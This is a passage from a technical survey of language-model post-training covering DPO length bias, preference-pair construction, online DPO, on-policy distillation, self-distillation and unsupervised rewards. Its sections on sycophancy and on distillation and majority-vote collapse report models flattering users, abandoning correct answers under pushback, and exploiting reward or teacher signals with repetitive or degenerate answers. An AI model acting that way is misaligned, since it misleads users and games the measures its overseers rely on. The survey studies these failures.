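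An older experiment helps explain why answers grow so much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues in which preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. The trained model's answers were about twice as long. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the model's own answers. DPO has no reward model for the policy to exploit, but the policy still shifts toward answers for which its implicit reward is wrong.

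Park and colleagues correct for length bias by subtracting a length penalty inside the loss. Ferrara and colleagues instead add a learned bonus to the margin whenever only one of the two answers has a named feature, so that the bonus absorbs the raters' bias instead of the policy. The bonus removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names and about half of the added length. The length penalty removed more of the added length, but left the implicit reward favouring short answers. At its published strength, the penalty cut answers to 138 tokens and increased the use of Markdown, the kind of substitution that Lamparth and colleagues warn about. The learned bonus works only on features that the developer thinks to name.

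### Agreement in open models

Preference training without RL is still a standard stage in training open models. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. SmolLM3 uses a close relative of DPO called APO and has no RLVR stage. According to the RLHF Book, preference tuning now mainly shapes style, with a smaller gain in capability.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy before and after preference training, using the checkpoints that the developers of these models released after each stage. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after SFT and after DPO or APO.

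| Test | SmolLM3, 3B | OLMo 3, 7B | Tülu 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or indulges the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy predated the preference loss. The largest later increase came in OLMo 3's RLVR stage, where agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

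Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different conclusion about the same OLMo model. They challenged its correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Both results can be right, because Yang and colleagues applied stronger pressure, using escalating rebuttals, some with citations. The model gave way to these more than half the time even before DPO, but it could still become much worse at resisting milder pressure.

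The increase came from how the preference pairs were made. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trains the policy towards whatever distinguishes the two models, including this tendency, even though almost none of the pairs involve a user disputing a fact. When Blank and colleagues trained on only these pairs, the model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

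KTO and five other preference losses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase, so the contrast between the two writers seems to cause most of the damage.

Having GPT-4.1 choose between answers from many models caused a smaller rise in sycophancy. But AI judges have biases too. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), models trained on GPT-4o's labels gave answers about 200 characters longer than models trained on labels that simply favoured the larger model. A developer who picks the larger model's answers to avoid a judge's bias towards long answers may get more sycophancy instead.

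### Fresh pairs

A fixed set of pairs also becomes less useful as the policy changes, because the policy starts to write answers unlike any that the raters compared, and the data can't correct them. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows this on a standard set of human comparisons. As the policy moved away from the reference model, DPO kept getting better at predicting raters' choices on unseen pairs, but its win rate against the reference peaked and then fell. The win rate of RLHF with GRPO kept rising over the range tested. However, DPO had the higher win rate at the same distance while both policies were still close to the reference.

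In iterative DPO, the current model generates new answers, a reward model or verifier ranks them, DPO trains the model on the best and worst, and the cycle repeats. Online DPO is the extreme case, in which the model generates new answers for every update.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these schedules on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A verifier ranked the maths answers and a reward model ranked the rest, even in the offline runs, so the DPO runs differed mainly in how recently the model had written its answers. The last two columns show scores on general instructions, judged by GPT-4o.

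| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO perform about equally well, and both do much better than offline DPO. On maths, refreshing the answers every 100 updates was enough to match them. This is good evidence that DPO's disadvantage comes mostly from training on old answers and much less from its loss function. *Humanline* (2025) cites a consistent result, in which PPO restricted to a fixed dataset performs about as well as offline DPO. But it also notes that online DPO has closed much but not all of the gap with standard PPO.

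Using fresh pairs brings back most of the work that DPO avoids, because the model has to generate answers during training and something has to rank them. If a reward model does the ranking, the policy can exploit it again. In one case, online DPO did slightly worse than offline DPO on Danish tasks, which *CroCo* (2026) attributes to this exploitation. Answers can also keep getting longer, and the usual remedies do little to stop this. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a length penalty shortened the answers from iterative DPO by about 1%, and Park and colleagues' method shortened them by about 6%.

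### When DPO and RLHF differ

The proof that the two methods agree assumes a policy that can represent any distribution. Real networks can't, and Gopalan and colleagues use a tiny example to show how badly DPO can then fail. Three answers, A, B and C, have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them weights of $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's weight always lowers B's. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

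Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. With $\beta=1$, DPO fits them by moving $\theta$ to about 1. A's probability rises to 67%, but the probability of B, the best answer, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops to about 0.85. No rater made a biased choice, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. A reward model would learn from the few comparisons involving B that B is the best answer, and RL would then move $\theta$ the other way.

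Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out the general pattern for unlimited data.

| | Reward model can fit the raters' preferences | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy is too limited | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

An experiment tested this theory with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, but online DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen instead. These models are very small by current standards, but the results match the theory.

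In this theory, a reward model is "misspecified" if it can't fit the raters' preferences, whether or not those preferences are right. DPO's advantage in the top right of the table is that it follows the raters more faithfully, which doesn't help if the raters reward flattery. A weak reward model might even miss some of their bias, though this isn't reliable.

In theory, RLHF does better than DPO when data are limited. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas a DPO policy has to estimate, at every token, how good the answers that could follow are likely to be, which is harder to learn. In a simplified two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, Shi and colleagues show that the reward model's error can shrink like $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, and ignoring constants, the reward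 model needs about a third as many comparisons. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. So when human labels are the main expense, training a separate reward model may be worth the added cost.

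## Teaching token by token: distillation from a stronger model or from feedback

Preference pairs and pass/fail checks judge whole answers, so neither shows a model where an answer went wrong. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model grades every token of the student's own attempts, so the student gets a signal even when they all fail. But the teacher's quality limits the quality of the signal, and someone has to make or find a suitable teacher first.

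### How the teacher marks an attempt

One training step works like this:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the program records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass, without writing anything, and returns its own probability for each of those tokens.
3. The program sets each token's advantage to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
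4. An ordinary policy-gradient update applies these advantages.

Suppose the student writes a multiplication sign to which it gave probability 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05. The advantage of that token is $\log(0.05/0.5)\approx-2.3$. A token with probability 0.4 under the student and 0.8 under the teacher has an advantage of about +0.69. A 1,000-token answer yields 1,000 such numbers, while a pass/fail reward yields at most one bit.

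On average, the advantage at each position is the negative of the reverse KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big],$$

so training pulls the student towards the teacher in the situations that the student gets itself into, as DAgger does. The word "reverse" means that the average runs over the student's choices. SFT on the teacher's text minimises the forward KL divergence, where the average runs over the teacher's. If a teacher solves half its problems with algebra and half with geometry, a student that only ever uses algebra has a reverse KL of $\log 2\approx0.69$ and an infinite forward KL. Reverse KL therefore lets a small student settle on one method that it can carry out well.

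In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, although the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The tokens that begin the misleading lines of reasoning get the largest penalties. The wrong final answer gets no penalty, because it is predictable from the text before it.

### What distillation saves

The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, compared RL with on-policy distillation from similar starting points. Thinking Machines reproduces their figures:

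| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results for a tenth of the GPU time, not counting the cost of training the teacher.

Thinking Machines then ran its own version, first fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with solutions from a reasoning model. This brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from earlier progress, the company estimates that supervised fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, distillation takes a ninth of the compute if the solutions already exist, and a thirtieth if a teacher model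 still has to generate them.

In a more direct comparison, Thinking Machines trained a base model with RL on maths problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in under 10 steps, while RL had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute than RL.

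This teacher exists only because the company had already paid for the RL run. A developer who wants only that one model would save nothing by distilling it. Thinking Machines suggests that most of the compute in RL goes to searching for a good strategy, and that copying the strategy takes little compute once RL has found it. Distillation saves compute when the results of one search can be used to train several models, or when someone else has already released a suitable teacher.

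*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) draws a practical rule from this: developers with few checkable problems should use them for RL on a larger teacher, then distill that teacher into the small model. Running GRPO directly on a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 75.9% on MATH and 19.8% on AIME 2024. Running RL on an 8-billion-parameter teacher and then distilling it into the small model gave 79.3% and 25.2%. Distilling the same teacher before RL did worse than direct GRPO. The comparison counts checked problems but not compute, and RL on the larger model takes more compute per rollout.

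### A higher score does not make a better teacher

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a strong teacher can fail completely. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. One teacher, JustRL, was the same model after further RL, and distilling from it closed more than 80% of the performance gap between student and teacher. The other teacher, the 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family, scored slightly higher than JustRL, but the student didn't improve at all when distilled from it.

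They then reversed the roles and made JustRL the student. With its own pre-RL version as the teacher, JustRL lost everything it had learned from RL. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher it fell to about the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL did. The two teachers, both DeepSeek models, had learned from similar data and apparently gave similar probabilities on JustRL's text, so the larger one had nothing different to teach despite being better at maths.

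Li and colleagues conclude that a good teacher needs to reason similarly to the student and to know something the student hasn't already seen. They can't fully explain the failures. The unsuccessful teacher gave correct answers higher average scores than wrong ones about as reliably as JustRL did. They suspect that its signals on different tokens cancel out in the update but haven't tested this.

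Distillation works less well on long answers, even with a good teacher. Li and colleagues cut off the student's attempts at various points and had the teacher continue them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points more accurate. Training worked best with a limit of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per answer and became unstable at 10,000 or more. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose attempts can be far longer.

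Distillation may also raise a student's scores without teaching it to solve new problems. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the same student with the JustRL teacher and raised its average accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the untrained student solved about as many problems as the trained one. After drawing more samples from the untrained student and checking solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. They did not draw extra samples from the trained student. The teacher was also an RL-trained version of the untrained student, so a teacher from a different background might add more.

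### Reusing a small model's RL run

If JustRL is useful because of what RL changed, a developer can try to transfer only that change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model before and after RL. By the identity behind DPO, the log-ratio of the two versions' probabilities for an answer equals the original reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a larger student can write its own answers and be rewarded on each token according to how much more or less likely RL made that token in the small model. A KL penalty keeps the student near its starting point.

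Ordinary distillation from JustRL, which scores 51.3% on AIME 2024, lowered the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 56.7% to about 50%, while distillation with the log-ratio raised it to 63.1%. The log-ratio also raised Qwen3-4B, which already scored far higher than JustRL, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight GPUs. Feng and colleagues compare this with a published RL run on the same model that took at least a week on 32 GPUs to reach a similar score, but the four hours don't include the RL run on the small model.

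The identity holds only for a policy that has reached the ideal optimum, and the follow-up *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) does not assume that a real RL run reaches it. The log-ratio also carries over any flaws in the reward. If the small model learned to flatter its users, the larger one would learn to do so too.

### Is the signal "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines describes reverse KL as "unhackable", because a low value always means the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability. Cui and colleagues tested a case where distillation goes wrong. They used Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter base model as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher, and cut answers off at about 8,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME problems.

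| | Accuracy | Answers that hit the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student learned to produce rambling, repetitive answers, which the teacher hardly ever does, yet the training curves looked normal. Cui and colleagues also sorted the untrained student's answers by their average advantage. The 10% that the teacher scored highest were much longer and more repetitive than the rest, and almost none were correct. The teacher's scores were biased before training began, and training amplified that bias, as RLHF amplifies a bias in a reward model.

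Repetition gets high scores because language models tend to continue a pattern, so once a sentence has appeared many times, the teacher also gives high probability to another repeat. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), inserting sixteen repetitions into a student's text reduced the KL divergence 63-fold. Suppose an ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens with an average advantage of −0.2. If the student adds 7,000 tokens of repetition with an average advantage 1/63 as large, the average for the whole answer improves to −0.028, although the repetition adds nothing useful. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the total advantage kept rising while performance fell. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that kept reasoning after reaching a valid answer, while the teacher still gave high probability to the superfluous tokens.

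The "unhackable" claim is true of each next token but misleading about the whole answer, because the teacher's probabilities depend on the text so far, which the student writes. A student that matched the teacher perfectly at every step would write like the teacher and wouldn't get stuck repeating itself. A weak student can't match the teacher everywhere, but it can lower the measured divergence by moving into text where agreement is easy.

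Two fairly simple measures help. When Cui and colleagues ignored every answer that hit the length limit, average accuracy over four competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the answers still counted towards training. Starting from a student already fine-tuned on the teacher's text gave 16.4% and avoided the collapse altogether, partly because that student was better to begin with. Both measures target rambling and would miss other biases a teacher could have.

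Another precaution is reward-gated distillation, which uses a verifier to decide when to trust the teacher. A teacher may give high probability to a plausible but wrong solution, or low probability to a correct one that takes an unfamiliar route. The gate stops these signals from reaching the student, but it works only on tasks with a verifier.

Adding a verifier's reward directly to the teacher's signal can make training fail. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) reports a run on arithmetic word problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the reward's gradient was about 10,000 times as large as the teacher's. The reward checked only the final number, so the model learned to check its work over and over, its answers grew longer, and its reward fell to 0.07. Putting the two gradients on the same scale, and using the teacher's only where it didn't conflict with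 the reward, brought the reward to 0.82.

### Restoring what training erased

An older version of a model can also serve as the teacher. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. Training Qwen3-8B on the documents alone raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat made up 30% of the training data, the model scored 36% on the documents and 79% on instruction-following. The company then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into this second model, using general chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. This distillation required no reward model and no new human labels.

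Losses like these are common after SFT and milder after RL. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that RL reached similar scores to SFT on new tasks while consistently forgetting less. How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for this relationship.

An experiment in *RL's Razor* shows why RL changes a model less than SFT does. The model sees an image of a digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, it can answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. RL reinforces whichever correct answers the model already tends to give. SFT teaches the answers in the labels, and if those always use 0 for even digits, the model has to change much more than the task requires. Forgetting had the same relationship to KL divergence under both methods, so the choice of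 algorithm seems to matter mainly because it affects how far the model moves.

This result is somewhat surprising, because reverse KL concentrates probability on a few answers and might be expected to wipe out the others. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) examines this using simple bell-shaped distributions. If the starting distribution has a single peak, SFT can forget less than RL. But if it has several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model with many abilities, RL can move one peak towards the new task and leave the rest alone.

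Training a model on its own text doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. Each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution by chance, so each update moves the model a little, and the fixed answers gradually become off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps generating new text while the teacher stays fixed, so training pulls the student back toward the teacher.

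### When the model is its own teacher

The strongest models have no better model to learn from, but their developers can still create a teacher by giving a copy of the student more information. For example, a program that fails a test often produces an error message, and a model given that message can frequently tell what went wrong. GRPO discards the message and uses only the reward, which is zero for a failed test.

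Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this information in a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model makes its attempt $y_i$ as usual and receives feedback $f_i$. The program then puts the feedback into the prompt and computes the probabilities that the same model would now give to the tokens of its original attempt. The two methods' advantages for token $t$ of attempt $i$ are

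$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i,t}=r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G),\qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,f_i,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

The GRPO advantage, shown here without the division by the standard deviation, is the same for every token in an attempt. The SDPO advantage is near zero wherever the feedback makes no difference. In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n," with no corrected program. With this feedback in the prompt, the model gives much lower probability to the part of the code that sets the upper limit, and the probabilities for most of the rest stay the same.

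SDPO also works when the environment returns only pass or fail, as long as at least one attempt in the group passes. It uses the successful attempt as feedback for the others. If every attempt fails, SDPO can still learn from error messages when the environment provides them, whereas GRPO gets no learning signal from such a group.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Both methods trained on the test problems, with half of the test cases visible, so the scores are better evidence of how well they learned these problems than of how well they would do on new ones.

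An ablation suggests that SDPO benefits from both the feedback and the token-level signal. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each attempt, giving every token in it the same value, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. Combining error messages with the model's own correct solutions also worked better (48.3%) than using error messages alone (39.9%) or solutions alone (42.6%).

On science questions and tool use, which produced no error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. More than half of SDPO's lead comes from one of the ten comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on chemistry. GRPO was ahead on biology with both models tested.

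#### Problems the model has never solved

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on nine problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They ran it on one problem at a time, updating the model after every 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other two methods to reach a 22% chance of success.

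For most of these problems, the model failed every time even when it could see the feedback. It could apparently recognise a bad step without being able to write a good program, and many small corrections eventually produced one. SDPO is therefore one of the few methods that can learn before the first success. However, nine problems is a small sample, and the method depends on informative error messages, so it would learn little from a bare "wrong".

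SDPO also needs a capable model. It beat GRPO by a large margin on bigger models but only slightly on small ones, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The teacher also must not change too quickly. When it was always an exact copy of the current student, training eventually broke down and the best score was 36.1%, compared with 50.6% for a teacher kept close to the starting model.

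Feedback can also come from people or from a judging model. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that a written critique contains more information than a score and costs less than a full demonstration. In their method, the model revises its answer after reading the critique, then learns to produce the revised answer on the first attempt. Ordinary RL on the whole conversation improved the revisions but did little for first attempts.

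Song and colleagues use the success rate of the first attempts as the baseline for the revisions. If 20% of first attempts and all revisions are correct, each revision gets an advantage of 0.8. Comparing the revisions with one another would give them an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing. With this baseline, their method beat GRPO on puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

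### A teacher that knows the answer

The extra information can also be a complete solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces *On-Policy Self-Distillation* (OPSD), in which the same model acts as teacher, with a reference solution in its prompt, and as student, with only the problem. OPSD matched GRPO on competition maths while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens, mainly because it trained on answers of at most 1,024 tokens, compared with up to 16,384 for GRPO.

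Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that on-policy self-distillation can harm models that reason at length before answering. They trained five such models and tested them with a limit of 38,912 tokens per answer. The table shows average accuracy over three maths competitions.

| Model | Before OPSD | After OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
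| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The smallest model lost 17% of its original accuracy. The 4,096-token limit on training answers does not by itself explain the loss, because ordinary distillation from Qwen3-8B under the same limit raised the model's accuracy to 39.2%. Giving the same teacher the solutions lowered the student's accuracy to 35.0%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

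A teacher that can see the solution doesn't need to reconsider, and a student can copy its confidence without knowing the answer. Kaur and colleagues looked at words such as "wait" and "hmm", which signal that a model is starting to reconsider. Ordinary distillation gave these tokens positive advantages, while the teacher with the solution gave them negative ones. Models trained with that teacher reconsidered less often and wrote shorter answers. With a budget of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as the original models or better, but they lost the gains that the original models got from thinking for longer.

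This raises some doubt about whether SDPO's shorter answers are an advantage, as Hübotter and colleagues present them. Its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and more accurate. The model may have been cutting useless repetition on those tasks, but on harder ones the same training could stop a model from reconsidering its reasoning when it needs to.

### When a better teacher lowers the reward

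*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that distillation can make a student worse even when the teacher is better on average, because reverse KL compares log-probabilities. Suppose there are three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table shows a student, a better teacher, and the student after an idealised update that moves it a tenth of the way towards the teacher.

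| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1% | 69% | 30% | 0.355 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.505 |
| After a reverse-KL step | 1.9% | 57.8% | 40.3% | 0.308 |
| After a forward-KL step | 5.9% | 62.2% | 31.9% | 0.370 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so reverse KL strongly reduces its probability. The lost probability goes to the other two answers roughly in proportion to how common they already are, so most of it goes to the bad one. A forward-KL step mixes the student's probabilities with the teacher's, so the average reward moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher's. With a fixed teacher, enough reverse-KL steps would eventually correct this, but in self-distillation the teacher usually changes along with the student.

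Another problem is that SDPO and OPSD adjust each token according to the disagreement at that token alone, so they don't penalize an early choice for leading the student into a situation where it does badly. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step task where training this way settles on a policy with an average reward of 1/3, while also counting later disagreement raises the average to 2/5.

Their method, DistIL, fixes both problems. It minimises

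$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DistIL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far, and $a$ runs over the possible next tokens. The student still writes the text, but the loss raises each possible token in proportion to the teacher's probability for it. The update also charges each token for disagreement further on. Because samples from the teacher are enough to estimate the loss, the teacher can be a person or a model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

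On the programming problems, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. On science questions with Qwen3-8B, their averages were 76.1%, 73.0% and 71.1%, respectively. DistIL's lead over SDPO is small compared with the variation between runs. On biology, for example, SDPO scored 63.6% in this paper and 56.8% in the original SDPO paper, with the same model and training time.

DistIL's clearest advantage is over methods that need a successful attempt to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues collected 738 maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in any of 512 attempts, and gave the teacher the solutions. GRPO did not change the model, and SFT on the solutions made it worse on most tests. DistIL did best overall, beating the next-best method on AIME 2025 by 3.8 points with that model and by 1.4 points with Qwen3-8B.

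It is less clear how much the flaw with early decisions matters in practice. Thinking Machines also ignores later tokens, and found no benefit when it tried counting them. In principle, counting them could even encourage repetition, because the student and teacher agree almost perfectly on the next token once the text is stuck in a loop.

### Changing the prompt and leaving the weights alone

Written feedback can improve a system without training the model. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model runs a task on a few examples, reads the results along with any error messages or comments, and rewrites its own prompt. If the new prompt scores better on those examples, it joins a pool of candidates. The program then picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one problem, so a prompt with an unusual strength can still be chosen even if its average score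 is low.

In one task, the model had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first result. GEPA expanded the original one-line prompt into a page of advice, including a tip to search for the wider region when the first result covers only a small parish. Over six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as few as 1/35 of the rollouts. GEPA suits developers who can't change a model's weights or can run only a few hundred attempts. However, the model gains only skills that instructions can convey, and because GEPA still selects prompts by score, a biased score will favor prompts that exploit the bias.

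## Signals drawn from the model itself

The methods so far use judgement from outside the model, whether from a verifier, a rater, an expert, a teacher or an error message. Other methods compute the training signal from the model's own answers and probabilities. They need neither a verifier nor human ratings, so a developer can train on questions that nobody has answered. But these signals are only proxies for correctness, and each relies on an assumption about when the model tends to be right.

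### Agreement among answers

In majority-vote training, the model answers each question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Attempts that give this answer get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and an ordinary RL update follows. The method relies on correct attempts agreeing with one another while incorrect attempts give many different answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, makes one common mistake 45% of the time, and gives another wrong answer the remaining 15%. The common mistake wins the vote, so it earns 1 and the correct answer earns 0. The ideal result of RL multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. With $\beta=0.5$, the common mistake gets a weight of $e^2\approx7.39$, and its share becomes

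$$\frac{0.45\times7.39}{0.45\times7.39+0.40+0.15}\approx0.86.$$

The correct answer's share falls from 40% to 10%. If the first two shares had been swapped, the same training would have raised it from 45% to 86%.

Real votes use a limited number of attempts, so the result varies. With 16 attempts per vote, the correct answer in this example still wins a little over a third of the time, and early updates partly cancel out. But on average the updates favour the common mistake, and each gain makes the mistake more likely to win the next vote. Once the mistake makes up 60% of the model's answers, the correct answer wins only about 6% of votes.

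When the model never solves a problem, a vote still produces a reward, but that reward always reinforces a wrong answer, so voting does not cure sparse rewards.

### Confidence

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards avoid this by scoring the model's own next-token probabilities, so they also work on essays. One version, self-certainty, is the average distance between those probabilities and a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary:

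$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, predicted probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08, while 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 0.12. The score does not depend on whether the most likely token is correct. Repetitive text can also score highly because it is predictable.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) conclude that training on either kind of reward sharpens the model's initial distribution, so outputs that were already likely come to dominate. This helps if the model tends to be confident when it is right, and does harm otherwise.

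### What happens in longer runs

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) tested both rewards on Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 problems. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts, so they still needed the true answers to choose the training set.

Under majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose pretraining had included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved and stayed stable. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at maths even as its training reward rose. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving 0 as its final answer to every question. In one attempt it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. Since all the attempts agreed,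 they all received the full reward. GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero when their rewards are equal, so the reward could not correct the model's behaviour.

Confidence rewards collapsed in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that coped with majority voting, collapsed after only about 200 steps on maths. He et al. found the same rise and fall with every method they tried, and its timing depended more on the model than on engineering choices. Researchers who stop training at step 100 may therefore report a real improvement that would soon have disappeared.

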